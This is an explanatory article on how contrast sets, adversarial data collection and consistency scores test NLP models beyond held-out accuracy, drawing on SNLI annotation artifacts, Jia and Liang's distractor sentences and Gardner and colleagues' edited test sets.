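# Contrast sets and adversarial evaluation: testing models beyond held-out accuracy

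## What does accuracy on a held-out test set show, and what can it miss?

Researchers usually test a machine learning model for a task such as sentiment analysis or question answering on a held-out test set, which contains items with known answers that were not used in training. Contrast sets and adversarial evaluation are further tests for models that already do well on the held-out set. To build a contrast set, people edit test-set items by hand in small ways that usually change the correct answer, then check whether the model's answer changes too. In adversarial data collection, people write new items while watching a live model's answers and earn a bonus for items the model gets wrong.

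Interest in both methods grew around 2020, when ordinary test scores had become hard to interpret. Bowman and Dahl noted in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that the best systems by then approached or passed human scores on all nine tasks of GLUE, a popular suite of language benchmarks. The same systems could fail badly on simple cases meant to test the same skills.

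### What the score estimates

Researchers usually start with one pool of examples, each an input with a gold label (the answer that counts as correct). They split the pool at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., because each training or test item is drawn separately from the same distribution. A model's i.i.d. test accuracy is the share of test items it answers correctly.

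Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what this number licenses. For a model $f$ and $n$ test items, the observed error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where, for accuracy, $\ell$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. It estimates the expected error $R(f)$, the average over all the items that the same source could ever produce. Three conditions together suffice for the estimate to be sound: the test items are independent of the model, they are i.i.d. draws, and there are enough of them. With 10,000 test items and an accuracy near 90%, the 95% margin is about 0.6 percentage points either way, so sampling noise is seldom the main worry.

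Held-out accuracy estimates performance only on the distribution that produced the dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat any claim about other datasets, or about the task itself, as a separate inference with its own conditions. Their example is ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Comparisons between models were therefore more reliable than the scores themselves.

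A model fitted to examples has no built-in way to distinguish a feature that determines the label from one that merely tends to accompany it. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that this does not harm the accuracy estimate from an i.i.d. test, because every correlation that held in training reappears in the test data with the same strength. For the same reason, the test cannot reveal that a model relies on an accidental correlation in the dataset, because that reliance also raises its test score.

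### Gaps that training and test data share

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example in which a model sorts points in a plane into classes. The true decision boundary, the line that separates the classes, is complicated, and a model would need to follow all its bends to do well across the whole plane. If the collected data leaves out certain regions, including those where the bends matter, a much simpler boundary separates the remaining points. A random split leaves the same regions empty in both the training and test sets, so a model with the simple boundary scores well on the test set.

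Gardner and colleagues call such an omission a systematic gap: the task includes a kind of input that the dataset lacks, in training and test data alike. The cost is easy to write down. If the missing kind makes up a share $g$ of the inputs that the task covers, then

$$\text{error on the task} = (1-g)\cdot\text{error on the sampled kinds} + g\cdot\text{error in the gap}.$$

A test set estimates error only on the kinds of input it samples. If the kinds it leaves out make up 20% of the task, a model could score 100% on the test and be right on as little as 80% of the task. A larger test set drawn the same way would reduce the uncertainty in the test score but still leave out that 20%.

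Filling every gap would solve the problem, but Gardner and colleagues think this is usually impossible. They propose checking small neighbourhoods instead. In the toy case, they take one test point, called the pivot, and add points close to it, including some across the true boundary. The simple boundary misclassifies the points that are across the true one. Real language can't be laid out on a plane like this, and even an expert can't list the gaps in a text dataset by intuition. Researchers have still found some of them, and the best-studied come from a task called natural language inference.

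### An artifact at work

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text entails a second sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. For many years its standard dataset was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 crowd workers saw photo captions without the photos. For each caption, they wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the caption "A soccer game with multiple males playing", for example, a worker wrote the entailed sentence "Some men are playing a sport". The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs. *Lost in Inference* (2024) describes a later corpus, MNLI, which followed a similar procedure with texts from nine sources.

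The second sentence alone should not determine the label, because the task is to judge that sentence against the caption. For example, whether "The man is sleeping" is true, false or undecided depends on what the caption says about the man. A model given only the second sentence should do little better than random guessing. The workers had to write one sentence for each of the three labels, so the labels are almost equally common and a random guess is right about one time in three. Always choosing the most frequent label gets 34.3% on the SNLI test set.

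Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran this check in *Adversarial NLI* with RoBERTa, one of the strongest language models of its day. They trained one version on complete pairs from SNLI and MNLI and another on the second sentences only. On SNLI, the version trained on complete pairs scored 92.6%. The version trained on second sentences scored 71.8%, about 65% of the way from chance to the full model's score. On MNLI, the scores were about 91% and 62%, which puts the second-sentence version halfway between chance and the full model.

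Another model showed the same pattern. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) had run the same test with an older kind of network on ten NLI datasets. On six of them, the network did better than always guessing the most frequent label. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI (69.0% accuracy) and MNLI (about 55%), the two datasets for which people had been asked to write the second sentences.

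What such a model picks up is a set of habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with a simple text classifier that counts words and word pairs, and then looked for the words that gave each label away:

- Entailed sentences favour general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". A worker who needs a sentence that is certainly true can replace "dog" with "animal" or drop a detail.
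- Neutral sentences add details that the caption leaves open: adjectives such as "tall" and "sad", superlatives, and clauses of purpose or cause.
- Contradictions contain "nobody", "no" and "nothing". They also contain "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

Sentence length is also a clue to the label. The median neutral sentence has 9 words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed sentences have 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the worked example in the instructions encouraged some of this. Every SNLI writer saw it. For a scene with two running dogs, it gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and one about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence.

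An annotation artifact is a surface feature that predicts the label only because of how people made the dataset. It reflects a systematic gap in the data. In SNLI, "sleeping" points to contradiction because the dataset has hardly any valid entailed pairs with that word, such as a caption about a man dozing on a bench followed by "A man is sleeping". No individual item need be wrong, and Gururangan and colleagues state explicitly that the fault lies in the skewed sample. Deleting the easy items is therefore a poor remedy. If one removes every contradiction with "no" in it, the word survives mostly in the other two classes, and a new artifact replaces the old one.

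These results don't prove that a model which sees both sentences relies on the cues, since it could ignore them and reason properly. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into items that their word-counting classifier got right (Easy) and items that it got wrong (Hard). The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the Easy items and 72.7% on the Hard ones, as expected if it relied on the cues. But 72.7% is far above the one third expected from guessing, so the model had also learned much more than the cues. The gap was narrower for a later RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained without adversarial data, which scored 84.5% on the Hard items and 92.7% on the whole SNLI test set.

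Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023, and had each write its own version of part of the corpus. A classifier that saw only the second sentences scored between 86% and 96% on these versions, against 72% on the human-written one. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times among the 133,629 training pairs from GPT-4. Newer models may write with more variety, but repeating a fixed prompt a hundred thousand times tends to produce repeated patterns, whether people or models answer it.

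One response, which Bowman and Dahl favour, is to keep the i.i.d. test and repair the data. They want benchmarks so free of artifacts that a system can reach near-human scores only by showing the required behaviour, and they regard tests built from a model's failures as a poor substitute. Their diagnosis fits the SNLI evidence, since a random split of a better sample would have given a better estimate. But they concede that they know of no simple way to tell when a sample is good enough, and the artifacts in SNLI became widely known only about three years after its release. Until there is such a way, there is a case for checking a dataset by means other than its own test set, and researchers had several older ideas to draw on.

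### Where the tests come from, and how they differ

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two forms that differ in a single respect, such as "bat" and "pat", to show that the difference matters. Winograd schemas apply this idea to machine understanding, using pairs of nearly identical sentences in which a small change switches what a pronoun refers to. In "People raise dogs because they are obedient", "they" means the dogs. If the ending becomes "because they are afraid of thieves", it means the people. Relying on surface patterns helps little when the test includes both versions. One of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined consists of pronoun sentences of this sort. On that dataset, their model that saw only the second sentence of each pair did no better than always guessing the most frequent label, though the dataset's 3,400 pairs also gave it little to learn from.

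A separate line of work began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. The changes were practically invisible, yet in one set of examples the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise did far less damage. Networks still classified handwritten digits correctly about half the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but never classified digits with the much smaller calculated changes correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) concluded that even classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning the concepts that determine the correct label.

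Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, applied this kind of testing to text. They could not copy the method directly, because changing one word can change a sentence's meaning. Instead, they added a misleading sentence to the end of paragraphs in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and left the questions and answers unchanged. To write the sentence, a program first changed the question's meaning, for instance by replacing "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then made up an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer.

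When a program tried up to five added sentences on each model and kept the most damaging, the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. Jia and Liang also ran a version that added one approved sentence at random, without testing it on the model first. The models then averaged about 47, so roughly three quarters of the drop remained. People's average score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 in the random version.

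Jia and Liang recognized that the reading models they tested had a different weakness from image classifiers. The image classifiers were too sensitive, changing their answers when nothing relevant had changed, while the reading models were too stable, treating a sentence about NBC as if it answered a question about ABC. Which weakness a test can expose depends largely on whether the edit changes the correct answer. It also matters whether writers use a model's output to guide them, because items chosen for one model's errors tend to reflect that model's faults.

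| Kind of test | Does the correct answer change? | Does a model's output guide the writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast sets | Usually yes | No |
| Label-preserving perturbations, such as paraphrases and typos | No | Sometimes |
| Adversarial data collection | Usually no original to compare with, since people write new items | Yes, after every attempt |
| Adversarial examples in the sense of Szegedy and colleagues | No | Yes, through a search run against the model |

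Jia and Liang's distractor sentences are label-preserving perturbations, and that row is marked "sometimes" because they come in two versions. Contrast sets differ from Szegedy-style adversarial examples on both points, and Gardner and colleagues call the two almost methodological opposites. They edited without using models so that the edits would reflect the task's distinctions rather than the quirks of current systems.

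## How is a contrast set made?

Gardner and colleagues start from a definition that fits any kind of input. They treat the true decision boundary as a partition, meaning the complete list of possible inputs with the right label attached to each. If $d$ measures the distance between two inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small cutoff, the local decision boundary around a pivot $x$ is

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}.$$

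A contrast set is any sample of inputs $x'$ closer to the pivot than $\epsilon$, each paired with its gold label $y'$. The definition does not require the label to differ from the pivot's, though in practice it usually does.

For points in a plane, $d$ is ordinary distance, but text has no equally obvious measure. Counting changed words, for instance, makes it hard to choose a cutoff. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the two events, while turning a hostile film review into a favourable one usually takes changes in several places. A cutoff loose enough for the review would allow almost any rewrite of the sentence about Collins. Sampling changes at random wouldn't work either, since most would produce nonsense.

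Gardner and colleagues therefore leave both the distance and the sampling to experts on the task, who write inputs similar to the pivot but different in a way that matters. They accept that the score is only an upper bound on how well a model follows the true boundary near the pivot, because the model may also fail on neighbours that nobody wrote.

### The procedure on three datasets

Making a contrast set begins with a list of the phenomena that the dataset was meant to test. The editors then draw pivots from the existing test set, edit each one according to the list, record the new gold label and tag the edit with the phenomenon it targets. Each edit should change the answer but be small enough to leave any annotation artifact in place. It should also stay within the skills that the dataset already tests, since the aim is to examine those skills more thoroughly. The list is harder to write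 for datasets such as BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google, because nobody designed those questions around particular phenomena.

DROP is a reading test on Wikipedia passages about American football games, census results and wars. Its authors wanted questions that require counting, sorting and arithmetic, but many of the questions are easier than that. The most frequent answer to "How many...?" is 2, questions about the order of events usually follow the order of the passage, and a large share need no chain of reasoning. Gardner and colleagues made three kinds of edit:

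- They added reasoning steps, using patterns from the football questions, which often ask for something like the difference in yards between a team's first and last touchdowns.
- They inverted meanings, changing "shortest" to "longest", or "How many countries" to "Which countries".
- They reordered events, by swapping them in the question, moving them in the passage or changing their dates.

Suppose a passage dates a siege to the spring and a treaty to the autumn, and the question asks which came first. If an editor swaps the dates, the answer becomes the treaty, although the passage still mentions the siege first. If the editor only swaps the order of the two events in the question, the answer stays the same. Even a hand-made contrast set can therefore contain edits that preserve the label.

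In NLVR2, a model sees two photographs and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence is true of them. Editors can change the sentence or the photographs. In the sentences, they changed "at least one dog" to "exactly one dog", dogs to cats, and a yellow dog to a green one. They also replaced single photographs with freely licensed ones from web searches. For example, if the left picture shows two dogs and the right shows one, "There are more dogs on the left than the right" is true. Replacing the right picture with one that shows two dogs makes the sentence false. The editor has to look at the pictures to know the new label, because whether "exactly one dog" is true depends on how many dogs they show.

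Dependency parsing is an older task in which a program links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. Phrases that begin with a preposition have long been difficult to link correctly. In "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti, but in "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating. The editor kept the preposition and changed a noun phrase next to it. For example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency", which moves the attachment from "talks" to "demanded". Few test sentences allow such a change, in part because some prepositions, such as "of", always attach to a noun. For each usable sentence, the editor had to find a phrase that sounded natural and then redo the affected grammatical annotation. One person made 150 of these edits, half moving the attachment from noun to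 verb and half from verb to noun.

Tags show which phenomena cause a model's errors, and choosing them in advance avoids sorting the errors into categories afterwards. On DROP, for example, the tags showed that the model did worst on reordered events.

### Time, and the reasons for the design

Gardner and colleagues report an average of 1 to 3 minutes per edit for most of their ten datasets, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits. Parsing edits took about 15 minutes each. They also report working times for each dataset. Where these are totals, dividing them by the number of edited items gives a somewhat wider range of times per edit.

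| Dataset | What the model must do | Edited items | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence against two photographs | Nearly 1,000 | 0.5 (text), 2 (image) |
| DROP | Reason with numbers from a passage | 947 | 1 |
| MC-TACO | Answer common-sense questions about time | 646 | 1.1 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 339 | 2.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Tell whether an argument is for or against a claim | 217 | 3 |
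| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 700 | 3 |
| MATRES | Tell which of two events came first | 401 | 3.7 |
| ROPES | Apply a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 974 | 4 |
| IMDb | Tell whether a film review is positive | 588 | 7.1 |
| English parsing | Attach a prepositional phrase | 150 | 10–15 |

Most of these times include checking the edit, which can take longer than making it. For PERSPECTRUM, one person spent a minute negating a claim, and two others then each spent a minute judging whether the argument now supported it.

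Gardner and colleagues want a dataset's authors to create its contrast set. The authors know which distinctions they meant to test, and these are hard to explain in instructions for crowd workers. Creating the contrast set also takes little effort compared with building the dataset.

They also want editors to work without seeing any model's answers, except on a few trial edits at the start, when the answers can help editors decide which phenomena are worth the time.

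The third recommendation is to publish the contrast set together with the dataset. If it is added later, researchers will already have designed models and drawn conclusions using the flawed test, and the editors may already know what those models get wrong. Publishing both together also lets the dataset's creators state in advance what performance would satisfy them. Gardner and colleagues could not do this because all ten datasets were already in use, but they consider a late contrast set better than an ordinary test set alone.

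### Crowd workers as editors

A few months before Gardner and colleagues, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton gave crowd workers almost the same task in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), to produce training data as well as tests. Each worker had to revise a text to fit a new label while keeping it coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Kaushik and colleagues called the results counterfactual revisions. In one review, a worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

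For film reviews, the researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%. For NLI, workers revised either the first or the second sentence of an SNLI pair to fit each of the two other labels. For example, a worker kept the first sentence, "Students are inside of a lecture hall", and changed the second from "Students are indoors", an entailment, to "Students are on the soccer field", a contradiction. Three other workers then judged each new pair, and the researchers decided when they disagreed. About 9% of the data was discarded.

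These low rejection rates weaken the case against using crowd workers, at least for tasks that a short instruction can explain. Nobody has shown the same for tasks like parsing, where the editor must also produce a technical annotation. The crowd workers were not especially quick, taking about 5 minutes per review and 4 per revised sentence. The project cost $10,778, or a little under a dollar for each of the roughly 11,500 revisions in the final data.

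Kaushik and colleagues also gave each review to two workers and compared where they made changes. The edited positions overlapped by 42% for the shortest reviews, 16% for the longest and about 26% overall. Two people given the same target label therefore usually produce different neighbours of the same pivot, as one would expect if many different small edits can change the label.

### Computing the new answer

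Programs can easily produce label-preserving edits such as typos or simple word replacements. Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could do the same for edits that change the answer, because working out the new answer generally requires a system that can already do the task. A program can avoid this problem by using only edits whose effect on the label follows from a rule, or by working with data that already contain the answer in another form.

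Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, used the first method for NLI. Their program parses a sentence with a hand-built grammar of English, alters the parse and generates new sentences from it. A language model then picks the most natural one. The new label is derived by logic. For example, "Alice is driving a car" contradicts "Alice is playing piano", but changing the first sentence to "Alice may be driving a car" makes the label neutral, because it leaves open whether she is playing piano. Under their rule, putting one sentence in the future and the other in the past also makes the label neutral.

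Three experts checked 100 of the transformed pairs. They agreed with the program's label for 92% of the label-preserving edits but only 76% of the label-changing ones. The tense rule, for instance, fails on "Alice died" and "Alice will be eating", which still contradict each other. The program could transform only about a fifth of the sentence pairs in SNLI and MNLI.

*Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses a program to edit questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Each photograph has a scene graph that lists its objects, their attributes and their relative positions. For "Is there a fence near the puddle?" (yes), the program picks another object, such as a wall, checks that the graph contains none, and produces "Is there a wall near the puddle?" (no). With six question templates, the program could edit 29,000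 questions, about 22% of the validation set.

To check the labels, Bitton and colleagues had crowd workers answer original and edited questions without knowing which were which. The workers' answers matched the dataset's for 76.6% of the original questions and 72.3% of the edited ones. Most of the difference came from mistakes in the graphs, such as an object visible in the photograph but missing from the list. Looking up an answer in a graph is more dependable than inferring it by rule, but any error in the graph becomes an error in the gold label. The method works only where someone has already described the inputs in such detail.

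### Language models as editors and checkers

Language models can edit almost any text, which removes the limit on coverage. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, Lin (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, to produce 3,000 label-changing edits of SNLI items in 90 minutes. Lin reviewed a tenth of them by hand and judged the quality consistently high, but gave no error rate.

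Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, checked far more closely. They prompted GPT-4o, also from 2024, to make 17 kinds of small change to test items, from typos to negation and Singaporean English. For four classification tasks, the changed items then went through two rounds of human checking:

1. Annotators judged whether the text contained the intended change and still read fluently. They accepted between 50% and 93% of the edits, depending on the kind. Casual style did best, and changes to a word's prefixes or suffixes did worst.
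2. Annotators labelled the surviving items without seeing the original labels. Items that they marked as unclear dropped out.

In the second round, the kind of edit predicted the new label poorly. Negation changed the label of 53% of film-review sentences and 49% of items about what a pronoun refers to. Exchanging two people's roles, as in "Bob sued Bill" and "Bill sued Bob", changed the label of 82% of the pronoun items. A program that assumed negation always changes the label would have mislabelled about half of the negated items.

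The checking cost €7,233 for about 6,800 finished items, or just over €1 each. Kaushik and colleagues had paid about the same for human writing and checking together, though the later project used more checkers per item and paid them well above the usual rate. When a model writes the items, most of the money goes to establishing their labels.

Asking a model directly for an edit that changes the answer does not guarantee that the answer will change either. In *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), five open models made such edits, and 90 people judged samples of them. For film reviews, people judged that 42% to 73% of the edits had changed the sentiment, depending on the model and the prompting method. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) uses model-written changes of circumstance that should reverse the right answer to a safety question. Two annotators checked 88 of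 its 351 items and agreed on 84, but some of those were items they both rejected. The reported agreement statistic implies about ten such items, and a third reviewer rejected three of the four disputed ones, which suggests that about 15% of the reversals failed among those checked. Edits meant to keep the answer the same succeed more often. In *UNMASK* (2026), a human reviewer found the label intact in 94 of 100 edits that a model had already approved.

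Having another model check the labels saves human work, but its judgments can be unreliable. Wang and colleagues tried 15 judge models. Even with the best choice of judge, the estimated share of labels that had changed differed from the human estimate by about 23 percentage points on average. Those models date from early 2025 or before, but Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a related problem with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna. Each of their items paired a sentence meant to be grammatical with one meant to be ungrammatical. On 348 English pairs, the three models picked the same sentence as most people about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label people did not support, while a single person caught 47%.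 There were only 19 such pairs in English, and the difference was much smaller in a larger Quebec French set.

Tang and Qu also found that, among pairs whose labels people supported, ten small open models scored 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini flagged than on those it accepted. Removing everything Gemini flagged raised the ten models' average score by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of pairs at random. This filtering hardly changed the models' ranking, but it removed many valid items that they found hard. Gardner and colleagues advise keeping models out of the writing, but a model's quirks can still affect the test if it decides which items stay in.

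## How far do scores fall on contrast sets, and what does the consistency score add?

For each of their ten datasets, Gardner and colleagues tested one model that was at or near the best available at the time. Most of these models were pretrained language models, such as BERT or RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the dataset's training set. None had been trained on contrast items, and all scored lower on them than on the ordinary test set.

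| Dataset | Metric | Original test | Edited items | Change | Consistency | Average items per set, with pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | −25.7 | 39.0 | 2.5 |
| MC-TACO | Exact match | 38.0 | 14.0 | −24.0 | 8.0 | 2 |
| English parsing | Correct attachments | 64.7 | 46.0 | −18.7 | 17.3 | 2 |
| NLVR2 | Accuracy | 76.4 | 61.1 | −15.3 | 30.1 | 3.1 |
| ROPES | Exact match | 47.7 | 32.5 | −15.2 | 17.6 | 2 |
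| Quoref | F1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | −15.1 | 29.9 | 2.7 |
| BoolQ | Accuracy | 86.1 | 71.1 | −15.0 | 59.0 | 5.8 |
| MATRES | Accuracy | 73.2 | 63.3 | −9.9 | 40.6 | 2.7 |
| IMDb | Accuracy | 93.8 | 84.2 | −9.6 | 77.8 | 2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Accuracy | 90.3 | 85.7 | −4.6 | 78.8 | 2 |

The rows use different metrics, models and styles of editing, so Gardner and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. Exact match, unlike F1, gives no credit for a partly correct answer. The parsing score measures how often the parser attached the targeted phrase to the right word. Comparing points lost can also be misleading when the starting scores differ. The models for DROP and MC-TACO lost about the same number of points, but the DROP model kept two thirds of its original score, while the MC-TACO model kept little more than a third.

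Before any edits, the parser correctly attached 79% of all prepositions in the original data, but only 64.7% of those the editor had picked because their attachment was ambiguous. The choice of sentences therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, and the edits lowered it by another 19.

Editors tagged their edits by type, and the drop in score can vary a lot between types within one dataset. On a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model scored 67.5 on edits that added a reasoning step, 53.2 on those that inverted the meaning and 47.3 on those that reordered events. The last figure is rough because only 25 of the 100 edits were reorderings. Scores varied less by type on MATRES, which asks which of two events came first. The model got 66.5% right when the events changed places in the text and 60.0% when a word such as "once" became "before".

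### Do people find the edited items harder?

A drop in scores would mean little if the edits had made the items confusing or mislabeled them. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four datasets by answering at least 100 original items and one edited version of each. Nobody answered items they had edited themselves.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's change | Model's change |
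|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |

The film reviews are the clearest example. People and the model both scored about 94% on the original reviews, but the model scored almost ten points lower than people on the edited ones. Confusing text can't explain much of that gap.

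The Quoref result is less clear. Its questions test whether a reader can tell whom or what words in a passage refer to. Some edits added sentences between a name and later words that refer to it, or made the answer a fact about a person instead of the person's name. People's scores fell by 6.8 points, almost half as much as the model's, which suggests that the edits made some questions harder for anyone. With only about 100 items, chance could also account for much of a difference that size.

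The human check is limited because the people tested were researchers on the project, who knew what kinds of edit to expect. They also did not test themselves on DROP, MC-TACO or parsing, the three datasets where the model's scores fell most, so there are no human results to compare with those falls.

### What the consistency score measures

Average accuracy on edited items doesn't show whether a model gets both a pivot and its edited neighbour right. A model could answer all the pivots in one half of the sets and all the edited items in the other half, score 50% on each, and never once get a whole set right. Contrast consistency counts whole sets. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the collection of contrast sets, $\hat{y}(x)$ the model's answer and $y(x)$ the gold label, then

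$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\left|\{B \in \mathcal{B} : \hat{y}(x) = y(x) \text{ for every } x \in B\}\right|}{|\mathcal{B}|}.$$

The published figures include the pivot in each set. For DROP, Quoref and ROPES, where answers are spans of text or numbers, Gardner and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its F1 is above 0.8.

The consistency score counts a set only if the model gets every item right, so it is lower than accuracy even when the errors have nothing to do with decision boundaries. If a model gets each item right with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it gets a whole set of $m$ items right with probability $p^m$. At 90% accuracy, that gives 81% for pairs, 66% for sets of four and 53% for sets of six. A low consistency score on large sets may therefore reflect only ordinary, independent errors.

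Errors can also cluster within sets. BoolQ has the largest sets, with about five edited questions for each pivot. If errors were independent and every set were of average size, the reported accuracies would leave about 17% of sets fully correct. The model got 59% fully correct, so its errors must have been concentrated in a minority of sets. This can happen because some passages are hard throughout, or because a model gives the same answer to every version of a question and so misses all the edits that reverse the correct answer.

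### Comparing pairs with a baseline

The arithmetic is simplest for the five datasets with one edit per pivot. If a model gets a share $a$ of the pivots right and a share $b$ of the edited items, its consistency $c$ must lie in the range

$$\max(0,\ a+b-1) \;\le\; c \;\le\; \min(a,b).$$

If correctness on the pivot is independent of correctness on the edited item, $c$ equals $ab$. The difference $c - ab$ is the covariance between correctness on the two items. It is positive when a correct answer on one item goes with a higher chance of a correct answer on the other, and negative when it goes with a lower chance.

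| Dataset | Lowest possible | If independent | Found | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 78.0 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 84.2 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 76.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 85.7 |
| English parsing | 10.7 | 29.8 | 17.3 | 46.0 |
| ROPES | 0 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 32.5 |
| MC-TACO | 0 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 14.0 |

For the first two datasets the range is narrow, so consistency could add almost no information beyond the two accuracies. It is more informative when a model is right only about half the time, as the parser was.

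The IMDb row also contains an impossible number. If the model got 6.2% of the original reviews and 15.8% of the edited ones wrong, at most 22% of the pairs could contain an error, so consistency should be at least 78.0%. The reported figure is 77.8%, and rounding can't explain the difference. The original score must therefore come from reviews other than the pivots, or from another run of the model. This matters for the whole table, because the product of the two accuracies is a proper baseline only if both cover the same pairs. For ROPES, the accuracies also count exact matches while consistency uses the more lenient F1 rule, which could by itself lift consistency above the product.

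For parsing, Gardner and colleagues state that the 64.7% refers to the targeted prepositions in the unedited sentences. One edit could change several attachments in a sentence, so the percentages might not be shares of sentences. But all three match whole numbers of sentences out of 150: 97 correct originals, 69 correct edits and 26 pairs with both correct. They would match in this way if the researchers scored one attachment per sentence.

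Those counts imply that the parser got only the original sentence right in 71 pairs, only the edited sentence right in 43, and neither right in 10. It was therefore right on exactly one sentence in 76% of pairs, compared with the 51% expected if its errors had been independent. Each edit switched the correct attachment from noun to verb or from verb to noun, so a parser that ignored the changed noun and kept the same attachment would always get exactly one sentence right, and its consistency would be zero. The parser kept the same attachment in about three quarters of the pairs, which is a slightly weaker result than Gardner and colleagues' conclusion that it was almost always unable to change its attachment.

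Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, turned this kind of comparison into a score of its own. They take $n$ pairs and a model with $a$ correct answers among the $2n$ items, here as a count, not a share. If every way of distributing those correct answers is equally likely, the probability that exactly $c$ pairs are fully correct is

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

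The first factor in the numerator counts the ways to choose the $c$ fully correct pairs. The second counts the ways to spread the remaining $a-2c$ correct answers over other pairs, at most one per pair, and the power of two accounts for which item in each of those pairs is correct. Relative consistency, as Johnson and Marasović call it, is the sum of the probabilities for all values up to the observed $c$. A value near 100% means that an equally accurate model would hardly ever be more consistent, and a value near zero means that it almost always would be.

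In one example, two models are tested on 100 pairs. The first has 65% accuracy and 45% consistency, and the second has 75% and 55%. The second scores higher on both measures, but its relative consistency is only 37%, compared with 93% for the first, because a model with 75% accuracy would be expected to get about 56 pairs right by chance.

The method gives a relative consistency of nearly zero for parsing, 97.6% for PERSPECTRUM, 97.8% for ROPES and 95.2% for MC-TACO when applied to the 2020 results. The parser and the ROPES model have very different relative consistency even though their raw consistency was almost the same, at 17.3% and 17.6%. Johnson and Marasović had to assume that each dataset's original score also holds for its pivots. They left out IMDb, the only one of the five datasets where that assumption demonstrably fails.

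The high values are weaker evidence than the low one because, as Johnson and Marasović acknowledge, their formula assumes that all items are equally difficult. Two versions of an easy question are both easy, so correct answers will tend to come in pairs even if the model pays no special attention to the edit. This could also explain the high MC-TACO figure, which they read as a sign that the model had generalized well within the few cases it handled. Shared difficulty cannot explain a result far below the baseline, so the parsing result is the most informative of the five.

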